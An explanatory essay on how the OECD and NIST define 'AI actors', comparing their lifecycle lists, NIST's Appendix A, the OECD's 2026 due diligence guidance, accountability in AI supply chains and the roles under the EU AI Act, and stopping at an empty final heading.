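# "AI actors": the OECD and NIST term for those involved in the AI lifecycle

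## What the OECD and NIST mean by "AI actors"

In AI policy, "AI actors" are the people and organisations involved in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning to retirement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defined the term in 2019 in a non-binding Recommendation, also known as the OECD AI Principles. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted it in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. NIST quotes the OECD's definition but also lists as AI actors many people whom that definition leaves out, so anyone who finds the term in a policy or contract has to check which usage the writer meant.

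### The OECD's definition

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines AI actors as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". The term includes organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI, not just the people who write the code. AI actors are a subset of stakeholders, a wider group that the OECD defines as all organisations and individuals "involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or ...".

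A hospital might use software to estimate, from a chest scan, how likely a patient is to have lung cancer. The engineer who trained the model is an AI actor, because building models is part of the AI lifecycle. The hospital is also an AI actor because it runs the system, even if nobody there has seen the code. The patient is only a stakeholder. The result may matter more to her than to anyone else involved, but the OECD's test is whether a person takes an active part in the system's lifecycle, and having a scan doesn't count. If the hospital invited her onto a panel that tested the software before an upgrade, she would have a fair claim to be an actor too, because testing is part of the lifecycle.

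The OECD does not define "active role", so it is not always clear who counts as an AI actor. A doctor who reads the software's score and decides whether to order a biopsy is probably operating the system. Someone who types a question into a chatbot at home is harder to classify. The OECD's summary of its 2024 changes mentions co-operation with "AI system users, and other stakeholders", which does not settle whether such users are AI actors.

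The OECD asks different things of the two groups. It describes its five principles as relevant to all stakeholders but calls on AI actors, alongside governments, to put them into practice "according to their respective roles". Under the transparency principle, for instance, actors should give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. In the hospital example, the engineer's firm and the hospital would give the patient that information.

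### Where the Principles came from, and what changed in 2024

The OECD's work on AI policy began with a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, the OECD's account of the group's deliberations, says the experts produced a framework of the stages of the AI system lifecycle, the concept on which the definition of AI actors depends. The committee approved a draft standard in March 2019. The OECD's governing Council adopted it on 22 May as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it the following month.

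The Council has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024, after a five-year review, it made broader changes, many of them with generative AI in mind. The definitions of AI actors and stakeholders came through both revisions word for word. The lifecycle did not, as a comparison with the text that the OECD adopted in 2019 makes clear:

| Lifecycle in 2019 | Lifecycle since 2024 |
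|---|---|
| Design, data and models (planning, data collection and processing, model building) | Plan and design; collect and process data; build models or adapt existing ones to specific tasks |
| Verification and validation | Test, evaluate, verify and validate |
| Deployment | Make available for use, or deploy |
| Operation and monitoring | Operate and monitor |
| No separate phase, though a decision to retire the system may come during operation | Retire or decommission |

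An actor is anyone active in the AI lifecycle, so a change to the definition of the lifecycle changes who counts. Suppose the firm behind the hospital's software took a general-purpose model from another company and tuned it on chest scans, rather than training one from scratch. In 2019, that work could be called "model building" only on a loose reading. Since 2024, the firm has clearly been an actor, because the OECD now lists adapting existing models as part of the lifecycle. The phrase "make available for use" similarly makes it clearer that a company is an actor if it publishes a model for others to download but runs no service of its own.

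Retirement is the clearest addition. The 2019 text covered the manager who decides to switch a system off, since the OECD placed that decision within operation and monitoring, but it had no phase for the contractor who then, say, shuts the software down and moves the patient records elsewhere. The list is also looser now, because the OECD introduces it with the words "typically involves several phases", which leaves room for others.

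The 2023 revision of the OECD's definition of an AI system also affects who counts as an AI actor. The 2019 definition covered systems that worked towards "human-defined objectives" and produced predictions, recommendations or decisions. The current one allows for objectives that nobody has spelled out and adds "content" to the outputs, so the people who make and operate text and image generators are clearly included. The OECD presents this as a clarification, and a generous reading of the 2019 text would have included most of them anyway.

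### NIST's two audiences

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST worked on it for 18 months with more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) uses "AI actors" for the organisations and individuals that the framework is meant to equip. It quotes the OECD's definition in full, from the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*.

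The OECD and NIST accounts begin to differ in NIST's chapter on who should use its framework. NIST starts from a 2022 OECD scheme that sorts lifecycle activities into five dimensions. Four of them concern making and running a system: its application context, its data and input, its model, and its task and output. NIST's *Audience* (2023) identifies the actors in these four dimensions as the framework's primary audience. They carry out or manage the work on a system, from designing and building it to deploying, evaluating and using it, and they lead the effort to control its risks.

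NIST adjusted the OECD's scheme to give more weight to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the work of checking that a system does what it should. NIST wants this work to go on throughout the lifecycle, so that people can correct a system midway as well as after something has gone wrong. As good practice, it also separates those who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it.

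The fifth dimension, "People & Planet", represents human rights and the wider well-being of society and the planet. Its members form a separate audience that informs the primary one. NIST gives the name AI actors to everyone in this group, which covers trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, advocacy and environmental groups, end users, and "potentially impacted individuals and communities". They can explain what effects a system has or might have, supply norms, mark out limits on what it may do, and press for discussion of the trade-offs between values such as civil liberties and economic gain.

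The lung-cancer patient is therefore an AI actor in NIST's sense, though in an advisory role. NIST's distinction between its two audiences partly serves the same purpose as the OECD's distinction between "actor" and "stakeholder", but it divides people differently. End users are hard to place because NIST puts them in the advisory audience but also counts people who perform the "use" of AI systems in the primary one.

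### Who is on the list in Appendix A

NIST's *Appendix A* is a longer inventory of AI actors. Most of it consists of ten categories of task:

| Task category | The work | Some of the people NIST names |
|---|---|---|
| AI Design | Setting the concept and objectives; planning; gathering and cleaning data | Data scientists, product managers, system funders, members of impacted communities |
| AI Development | Creating, training and testing models | Machine learning experts, developers, legal experts |
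| AI Deployment | Piloting the system; checking that it works with older systems and complies with regulation | System integrators, operators, end users |
| Operation and Monitoring | Running the system and regularly assessing its output and impacts | System operators, auditors, compliance experts, researchers |
| TEVV | Examining the system or its parts; finding and fixing problems | People who verify and validate, ideally separate from those who test and evaluate |
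| Human Factors | Designing around users and studying their experience | Human factors professionals |
| Domain Expert | Supplying knowledge of the field of use | Practitioners and scholars |
| AI Impact Assessment | Examining accountability, bias, product safety, liability and security | Impact assessors and evaluators |
| Procurement | Buying models, products or services | Officials with financial, legal or policy authority |
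| Governance and Oversight | Directing the organisation that designs, develops or deploys the system | Management, senior leaders, the board of directors |

These are categories of work, and one person may fall into several. An evaluator, for instance, can belong to design, deployment and monitoring. The table also shows how broad an "active role" can be. The hospital's purchasing officer and board of directors never touch the software, but their role can reasonably be called active because they choose it and answer for its use. Even the "members of impacted communities" under AI Design fit the OECD's definition, since NIST lists them among people who help to plan a system.

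NIST lists a further group under the heading "Additional AI actors". The first two entries are third-party entities, meaning outside suppliers and evaluators of data, models or services, and end users. Both fit the OECD's wording reasonably well. NIST then adds affected individuals and communities, meaning everyone directly or indirectly affected by a system or by a decision based on its output. It notes that these people "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". The list also includes bodies that supply norms or guidance, such as trade associations and civil society organisations, and the general public.

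This list is wider than the definition that NIST quotes. A person whose only connection with a system is that a decision based on its output went against her plays no active role in its lifecycle, on any ordinary reading. In the OECD's vocabulary she is a stakeholder, and NIST's entry on affected people is close to the second half of the OECD's definition of that term. Whether such people should count as actors is disputed, but the AI RMF includes them.

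### How the list grew wider than the definition

NIST's drafts suggest how this happened. The initial draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 17 March 2022, divided the intended audience into four "stakeholder groups". "AI system stakeholders" had the most control over the design, development, deployment and acquisition of systems, and NIST expected them to be the framework's main adopters. "Operators and evaluators" ran or checked systems. "External stakeholders" included trade groups, standards bodies and advocacy groups. The fourth group was the general public, which fits naturally among stakeholders in both the OECD's sense and the everyday one.

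A reviewer for Avanade, a technology consultancy, objected to the grouping in comments on the March draft. The reviewer wrote that operators and auditors did not belong together because, with some technologies, such as facial recognition, the risk can lie in how people operate the system. In the 2023 text, NIST gives TEVV its own category but still lists operators and auditors side by side under Operation and Monitoring.

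NIST first called the audience "AI actors" in the second draft, issued on 18 August 2022, which included the OECD's definition. The draft kept the earlier groups. Trade groups and advocacy groups became "Other AI actors", and the entry on the general public moved to the new appendix almost unchanged. In August that entry still ended by saying that the public may provide the motivation for actions taken by "the other stakeholders". By January 2023 NIST had changed those last words to "the AI actors". This made the published text slightly inconsistent, because it lists the general public under the heading "Additional AI actors" but refers to the AI actors as a separate group.

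NIST made other, similar edits. It changed the August draft's call for a broad set of "perspectives and stakeholders" to "perspectives and actors" in the final version. In the entry on human factors, it replaced "appropriate stakeholders" with "other interested parties and relevant AI actors". NIST seems to have drawn up a list of stakeholders first and then applied the OECD's narrower label to it. This is an inference from the wording, but it explains the mismatch better than the idea that NIST read "active role" broadly enough to cover the whole public.

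### The framework in 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. NIST links the revision to the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This would have little direct effect on the list of actors. Appendix A names experts in "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" among those who carry out AI Design, and that phrase is an obvious candidate for deletion. The entries on affected communities and the general public mention none of the three subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to drop them, though it could narrow the list for other reasons.

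On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order is number 14434, according to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA explainer updated in November 2026. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written the day after the order for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, explains that the new term for now covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite older documents. A revised AI RMF would be a new document, so the order would presumably apply to it.

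NIST adopted the new terms quickly. By 30 September its topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*, though it still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. In November NIST announced a draft report on attacks against SI systems, addressed to those responsible for "designing, developing, deploying, evaluating, and governing" them (NIST, 2026). That month's bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) refers to "model developers, deployers, and users". NIST has not changed its 2023 wording on AI actors.

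## The case for a broad term with duties that follow role

The OECD and NIST use a broad term so that everyone involved in an AI system shares the same aims, but they make each party's duties depend on its role. Their main reason is that an AI system usually has several makers, none of whom controls all of it.

### Many hands on one system

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out what an organisation should achieve, says that people in charge of one stage of a system's life often cannot see or control the others. An early decision about a system's purpose can change how it behaves, and the setting in which people later use it can change its effects. Later stages can therefore undermine good intentions at earlier ones. For instance, the engineer behind the lung-cancer software may have trained it on images from one make of scanner when the hospital owns another.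 The engineer doesn't know what equipment the hospital has, and the hospital's staff don't know what the training data looked like. A rule that covered only developers or only hospitals would miss half of this problem.

The problem is worse with generative AI, because companies often assemble these systems from other firms' datasets, models and software libraries. NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024), a companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, warns that a fault may be difficult to trace to any one of these sources.

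Roles also overlap and change. The OECD notes that a company that develops AI may also design hardware or gather and label data. If the hospital began tuning the software on its own scans, it would take on some of a builder's duties under the OECD's approach, without first having to change legal category.

This reasoning supports wide coverage more than it supports any particular word. Legislators can also cover many parties by naming them one by one, as the EU did in its AI Act, but a broad term covers even companies whose line of work nobody thought to list.

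### Whom the OECD principles address

The OECD addresses its principle on inclusive growth and well-being (1.1) to stakeholders, who should "proactively engage in responsible stewardship" of AI. The lung-cancer patient is a stakeholder, but she has no specific duties under this principle.

Three of the other principles are for AI actors. Under 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, they should set up safeguards, such as human oversight, that cover misuse and unintended uses. Under 1.3, on transparency, they should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. "Where feasible and useful", they should also explain in plain terms the data and reasoning behind an output. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems.

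In Principle 1.4, on safety, the OECD says that AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe" and that "mechanisms should be in place" so that people can override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. It does not say who should meet either requirement. This is partly an accident of editing. The 2019 version also contained passages on traceability and risk management that did address AI actors, but in 2024 the OECD moved them to the accountability principle.

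The gap matters less than it first appears, because the OECD's general call on AI actors to act "according to their respective roles" also covers safety, and principle 1.5 makes them accountable for respecting the four principles before it. Every actor is therefore responsible for safety as far as its role extends. With the hospital's software, the firm would presumably build a way to turn off the scoring, and the hospital would decide who may use it and how doctors should work while the scoring is off. That division of labour is sensible, but readers have to work it out themselves because the OECD gives no method for deriving a task from a role.

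What it does provide, in 1.5, is a set of limits on how much anyone can expect of an actor:

- **Role and context** apply both to an actor's general accountability and to its duty to manage risk. A hospital does not answer for the model's design in the way that the developer does, and software that helps to diagnose cancer calls for more care than software that books appointments.
- **The state of the art** applies to general accountability and to traceability, meaning records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system. It excuses an actor from doing what nobody yet knows how to do, but it also raises the standard as methods improve.
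- **Ability to act** applies only to risk management, which actors should carry out at each phase of the lifecycle. A small clinic that rents its software cannot retrain the model, though it can report errors and stop using it.

These limits on duties make it reasonable to address one text to both a chip designer and a village clinic. They also allow each to argue that a particular job was someone else's responsibility, and because the Recommendation is not binding, no court will settle that dispute by relying on it.

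### How NIST matches tasks to people

NIST sorts actors by the tasks they perform at each stage of the lifecycle, which is already more specific than the OECD's "roles". It then tells each organisation to decide who does what. The NIST Core has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and several of the outcomes under "govern" concern the division of work:

| Outcome | What the organisation should have in place |
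|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Clear responsibilities for monitoring and reviewing how it manages risk |
| Govern 2.1 | Written roles and lines of communication that its staff understand |
| Govern 2.3 | Executives who take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI |
| Govern 3.2 | Distinct roles for people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them |
| Govern 6.1 and 6.2 | Policies on the risks that suppliers bring, and a fallback if high-risk outside data or systems fail |

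A hospital that followed this advice would name in writing the doctor who checks doubtful scores, the manager who can suspend the software and the executive who accepted the risk of buying it. If the software then missed a tumour, an investigator would know whom to ask. NIST lets the hospital choose the names, which is sensible because NIST can't know how every organisation works. It also says that the Core is not a checklist and that organisations may use only the parts they want.

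NIST is firmer about separating those who build a model from those who verify it. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A small firm could meet this outcome by bringing in a colleague from another team. But NIST gives internal bias and conflicts of interest as reasons for independent review, and a colleague does less than an outsider to remove either.

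The Generative AI Profile suggests actions under many of the Core's outcomes and adds a line of "AI Actor Tasks" to show whose work they concern. Action GV-1.7-001, for example, is to have protocols for deactivating a generative AI system when necessary. It falls under Govern 1.7, on retiring systems safely, which NIST labels with two tasks, "AI Deployment" and "Operation and Monitoring". A hospital with a chatbot for patients could use the label to assign the protocols to the team that runs the chatbot rather than the office that bought it.

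The label is only a rough guide, and NIST warns that not every task listed fits every action. It also covers a second action under Govern 1.7, on what to consider when retiring a system, from data retention to users' emotional attachment to it. The label does not identify a company either. If the vendor runs the chatbot on its own servers, both vendor and hospital could be doing "Operation and Monitoring", and each could assume that the other controls the off switch. NIST addresses this through contracts, advising organisations elsewhere in the profile to check that their agreements with vendors clearly assign liability and responsibility for incidents.

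Some labels do not describe duties. For example, NIST lists "Affected Individuals and Communities" beside an outcome on testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. NIST presumably wants organisations to hear from these people rather than assign them these tasks.

### The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies

The OECD went into much more detail in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), written mainly for multinational companies. Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for harm connected with its activities. The OECD divides companies into three groups according to what they do:

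- **Group 1, suppliers of AI inputs.** These companies provide data, labelling, code, computing power, chips or money. The guidance leaves out the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components, which the OECD covers elsewhere.
- **Group 2, companies active in the lifecycle.** They design, build, adapt, test, deploy or monitor AI systems, or operate them for customers.
- **Group 3, users.** They use AI in their own operations, products or services, and include banks, manufacturers and shops with no other connection to the technology.

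The OECD's advice to companies first looking for risks differs by group. It suggests that a supplier identify which of its customers develop AI systems and what they are making. A developer should keep an up-to-date register of the systems linked to it and study how people might misuse them. A user should list all the AI it uses, for instance in recruitment and marketing, and decide which uses need a closer look.

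The OECD explains in an endnote that its principles use "AI actors" for enterprises in the AI system lifecycle, roughly Group 2. The guidance therefore extends beyond AI actors to their suppliers and customers. Principle 1.5 already makes this distinction, listing suppliers and users separately from the AI actors who should co-operate with them. The hospital with the lung-cancer software, however, looks more like a Group 3 user here, although it is an AI actor under the OECD's definition. The OECD says that the groups are not rigid and that a company may belong to several.

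A company's group matters less than its connection with a particular harm. The OECD distinguishes three kinds of connection, using a test that it already applied to other industries:

| The company... | When this applies | What the OECD expects | The OECD's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | The company itself brings it about | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred | A developer trains a model on its subscribers' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks the data |
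| Contributes to it | Its actions cause the harm in combination with others' actions, or they cause, facilitate or encourage another party to do harm; minor contributions do not count | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its share of the harm, and use its influence to reduce the remaining risk | A firm sells surveillance software to an employer with a record of breaking up unions |
| Is directly linked to it | A business partner's harm is connected with the company's products, services or operations | Use its influence to make the partner prevent or reduce the harm and help to provide a remedy | A developer of skin-cancer software buys images from a firm whose workers suffer mentally from labelling graphic pictures |

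A company can influence a partner through contract terms or the promise of future orders. If it is the seller, it can also withhold updates, customer support or access to servers after the sale. Ending the relationship is a last resort, and the OECD accepts that doing so may be impossible where only a few firms make something essential, such as general-purpose AI or semiconductors. A hospital whose software depends on one of those firms may have little influence over that firm.

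A company's position can also change. If the skin-cancer developer keeps buying images and does nothing for the workers, its direct link may in time become a contribution. Finding that one company contributed does not clear the others, since the OECD says "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". The OECD does consider size and influence, and expects simpler systems from a start-up than from a large multinational.

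### Who answers for workplace surveillance

The surveillance example shows how the test divides responsibility. Company X develops and operates an AI system that monitors workers through cameras, emails, internal messages and the programs on their laptops. It can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues and frequent negative remarks about the company. Company X sells the system to Company A, which uses it in a distribution warehouse. Company A has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It then uses the system's analysis of employees' feelings to help decide whom to dismiss for apparently organising a union.

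The OECD treats Company A as causing the harm and Company X as contributing to it. X designed a product whose intended use was likely to harm people, did not build in sufficient safeguards, and supplied it to a customer whose record made harm more likely. Company A should therefore stop the harm and make amends to the workers. Company X should stop contributing to the harm, remedy its share, and put pressure on A. X is well placed to apply that pressure because it operates the system and could presumably suspend the service.

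In a second version, X gives an academic institution access to the same system for a study of worker productivity, but the institution also uses it to monitor its employees without their informed consent. This time the OECD finds that X "did not substantially facilitate" the harm, because the institution's reported use was unlikely to hurt anyone and X had no good reason to see it as a high-risk customer. X does not have to remedy what the institution did.

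The OECD does not say whether X is still directly linked to the harm. Under the OECD's definition it probably is, since the institution is a business partner and did the harm with X's product. The OECD would then expect X to press the institution to stop and to compensate its staff, even though X itself owes them no remedy.

X is in Group 2 and is an AI actor in both versions, yet it owes the workers a remedy in only one. This is good evidence that duties can follow conduct under a broad term. It also suggests that the term has little effect on the outcome, which depends on what X could foresee about its customer. The reasoning about safeguards is less convincing. The system is the same in both versions, so any missing safeguards are missing in both, but the OECD counts their absence against X only when the customer has a bad record. A vendor could conclude that checking its customers matters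 more than fixing its product, which is not what the rest of the guidance recommends.

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD keeps it separate from legal liability. A dismissed warehouse worker could still complain to a National Contact Point, one of the offices that promote the OECD's guidelines for multinationals and handle disputes about them. The office can offer mediation and make recommendations, and it must publish a final statement, but the process relies on the parties' consent.

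### A common language for different rules

The other argument for the term is that governments and companies need a shared vocabulary. In 2019 the G20 adopted principles drawn from the OECD's, which introduced the term to governments outside the OECD, including China's and India's. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI produced a set of guiding principles addressed to "all AI actors".

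One of the OECD's aims for the 2026 guidance is to give companies a common reference point across jurisdictions. The guidance's note on the word "deploy" shows why they might want one. In the OECD's principles, to deploy a system is to make it available for use, whereas a "deployer" under the EU AI Act is an organisation that uses one under its own authority. If a software firm supplied a system to a hospital under a contract that left "deployment risks" to the deploying party, that party could be the firm under the OECD's definition and the hospital under the EU's.

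The term "AI actors" has done less to solve this problem than "AI system" has. According to the OECD's glossary, the EU, NIST, the Council of Europe and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system, refer to it, or depart from it only slightly. The glossary has no entry for AI actors.

The OECD's comparison of the rules themselves is more useful. For each step of due diligence, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks, including 18 at the first step, but cautions that these are not equivalents. NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima code of conduct appear at every step up to public communication, but none appears at the last step, providing a remedy. A company could follow NIST's advice on documenting roles and still have no plan for compensating the people it harmed.

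## The case that the term is too broad to hold anyone responsible

A duty that falls on all AI actors "according to their respective roles" leaves open who must act. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and the lung-cancer software begins to miss tumours. The developer can argue that only the hospital knew about the new scanner, and the hospital can argue that only the developer could retest the model. A reseller could say that it only passed the software on. Each has a reasonable case, and the OECD's principles give no way to choose between them. If all three wait for one another, patients go undiagnosed and nobody has clearly neglected a duty.

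NIST's wording makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. NIST (2023) says that successful risk management depends on "a sense of collective responsibility among AI actors", and that determining whether AI is a suitable tool for a purpose, and how to use it responsibly, is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors". Since NIST counts affected people as AI actors, the patient would, on a literal reading, share responsibility for the hospital's decision to use the software. NIST almost certainly did not mean this. It goes on to say that a broad set of interested parties should inform such decisions, which suggests consultation. But it does not say who decides after the consultation, and a hospital board could cite "joint responsibility" to spread the blame for a bad purchase.

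Where life or liberty is at stake, NIST uses a narrower term than "AI actors" and says that "AI developers and deployers" should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices. The narrower term excludes patients, but "should consider" is a weak instruction, and NIST does not divide the work between developers and deployers.

Both bodies could fairly answer that their texts are voluntary and were never meant to assign liability, but that answer is weaker once other people start to rely on the texts. The OECD notes in its 2026 guidance that legal requirements increasingly incorporate due diligence expectations from its guidelines for multinationals, and it warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for compliance. Anyone who copies "according to their role" into a law or a contract still has to work out the roles.

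### Many hands

The objection is a version of the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about the problem in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who applied it to computers in 1996. By their account, Nissenbaum argued that there is rarely an individual to hold accountable for software because teams and organisations usually produce it, often with components from elsewhere. She also observed that vendors claimed strong property rights over their programs while disclaiming responsibility, in their licences, for what the programs did, even when a defect directly caused harm. She called the result a "vacuum" of accountability.

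Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since become harder. A vendor in the 1990s might build other people's components into its product, but it was still answerable for the finished product. Many companies now rent AI as an online service. Their application sends data to the provider's computers and gets a result back, but they never have a copy of the model. Some exam-monitoring software sold to universities, for instance, repackages Amazon's facial recognition service, so the university, the software firm and Amazon each control one part of what happens to a student. The chain can also change from one use to the next. If a system detects a face in a video, it may call a second service to identify the person and a third to raise an alert.

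A company in such a chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing about the links beyond. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the company's "accountability horizon". It undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it. The provider of a general-purpose service cannot foresee all its customers' uses, and the customers usually cannot inspect the model or its training. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably.

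The companies also differ in how much they can do about a problem. A small developer may depend entirely on one large cloud provider that has many other customers and barely depends on the developer. The provider can therefore offer a non-negotiable standard contract that disclaims responsibility for what happens through the service and reserves the right to change or withdraw it.

Cobbe and colleagues direct these criticisms at research and laws that look at one organisation at a time, so applying them to the term "AI actors" is an inference. The criticisms are especially relevant to NIST's framework, which depends on organisations being able to identify and manage their own risks. If the hospital cannot find out how a supplier trained the model, recording which manager is responsible for the model will not help much.

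The argument is compatible with a broad term, however, because responsibility is spread across the chain and a narrow list could miss some of those who share it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that people then allocate accountability badly. They want it to reflect the differences between companies, since some suppliers have no meaningful effect on the outcome while a few cloud companies matter to a great many chains. They suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, as banks do, but say they have no concrete scheme to offer.

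### Giving the duty to whoever can act

Brown (2023) wants policymakers to give "distinct responsibilities to the appropriate actor" in each AI supply chain. His explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is titled *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* and includes an example close to the hospital case. A developer sells a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays. The tool contains another company's voice recognition model, which adds doctors' spoken comments to the report. If the voice model transcribed "no growth" as "growth", the hospital would see the error first, but only the voice company could correct the model.

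Brown therefore wants companies and public bodies that deploy AI to know how their suppliers built it, and to have a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. He wants regulators to require this transparency, partly because small firms that sell directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk. He compares AI with hardware, where voluntary codes have a poor record. Gold illegally mined in Brazil may have ended up in phones and games consoles despite supplier codes of conduct and audits. His proposals are for British regulation and do not address the OECD's or NIST's vocabulary, but they would add specific requirements, which the phrase "according to their role" lacks.

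Industry has made a similar demand. The *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework*, which ACT | The App Association published in 2024 on behalf of small app businesses, recommends that those able to minimise risks, "based on their knowledge and ability", should have appropriate responsibilities and incentives to do so. The association has an interest in this rule, which would often move duties from its members to larger suppliers. It also wants requirements on small businesses to depend on demonstrated harms, which would delay some duties until someone had been hurt.

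The association's document is more revealing as a test of NIST's categories, because it sets its own list of roles beside the NIST tasks that each role performs. It divides developers into four kinds:

- **Foundation model developers** make or modify large general models, and should explain how others can adapt them and at what risk.
- **AI platform developers** build on those models to give other developers general tools, and should test for problems that the underlying models bring with them.
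- **Use case platform developers** tailor platforms to one sector, and should meet that sector's standards.
- **AI solution developers** make the finished product, and should design an interface that lets people act safely on its output.

The distinctions between these four roles are useful, but the association assigns all four the same seven NIST tasks, from deployment to governance and oversight. It gives none of them "AI Design" or "AI Development", which looks like a mistake. Two tasks, "Domain Expert" and "AI Impact Assessment", appear beside every role in the document, including end users and universities, so a hospital could not use it to single out who should assess the impact of its software.

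Some of this may be careless mapping rather than a fault in NIST's list, and ACT | The App Association does not present it as a criticism. But the association was trying to use the categories as intended, and they did not help it tell one developer from another. Its preferred rule also has a gap, because knowledge and ability often belong to different companies, as when the hospital knows that the scanner has changed and the developer can retrain the model.

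### The EU's named roles

The EU AI Act takes a different approach and attaches legal duties to defined parties. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, including many that people use in hiring, education and medicine. For these systems, the four main roles are as follows:

| Role | Who it is | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name | Control risks, document the system, design it for human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements |
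| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it |
| Importer | An EU-based party that places on the market a system bearing the name of someone outside the EU | Check that the provider has done the assessment and the paperwork |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU | Check the required marking and documents before passing the system on |

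A party can change role through its own conduct. Under Article 25, reproduced with its 2026 amendments in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. In all three cases, the original company stops being the provider of that system.

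Cobbe and colleagues criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of this rule because a customer who repurposed a rented service could become responsible for how the model had been trained, which the customer could not control, while the company that had trained it would face no obligations. The EU has answered part of the criticism. Under Article 25 as amended, the first provider must give the new provider technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing, where these are relevant to compliance. But the first provider escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A large provider could presumably do that with a line in its standard terms, which is the kind of contractual power that worried Cobbe and colleagues.

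The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the Act's duties on high-risk AI, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. According to a Council statement in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Until then, companies can read the precise duties in the Act, but no authority can enforce them.

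### Workplace surveillance under the Act

The Act's roles are easiest to compare with the OECD's through an example. Company X sells a surveillance system to Company A, which uses it in a warehouse to help dismiss suspected union organisers. If the warehouse were in the EU, X would be the provider and A the deployer. If X were American and sold through a French firm, the French firm would be the importer. The system would be high-risk because the Act lists both monitoring workers' behaviour and making decisions on dismissal as high-risk uses.

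This settles several things that "AI actors" leaves open. X would have to control the system's risks and design it for human oversight, whoever bought it, whereas the OECD faulted X for missing safeguards only when the customer had a bad record. A would have to tell the workers and their representatives about the system before using it, and appoint someone competent to oversee it. An authority could penalise either company for its own breach without first working out how much each had contributed to the dismissals.

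Part of the system might already be illegal. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. If the cameras detect "aggression" in that way, X may not sell the feature for that purpose and A may not use it.

In other respects the Act is less demanding than the OECD. It does not require X to look into A's record of breaking up unions, which was central to the OECD's finding against X. It requires A to inform its workers but leaves the question of consent to other laws. It also creates no right to compensation, so a dismissed worker would have to seek it under employment law or some other rule.

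The case also shows why the two meanings of "deploy" matter. X deploys the system in the OECD's sense, because it makes the system available, but A is the deployer in the EU's sense. The OECD places an EU deployer closer to the users in Group 3 of its guidance than to the AI actors in Group 2. Because A uses the system while X operates it, A may not be an AI actor under the guidance, even though the OECD holds that A caused the harm. The term would then be too narrow to cover the employer who misused the software, though it covers a company that tested it. NIST's usage differs from both, since its "AI Deployment" tasks include piloting a system, which a customer might well do.

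### Where the legal roles blur

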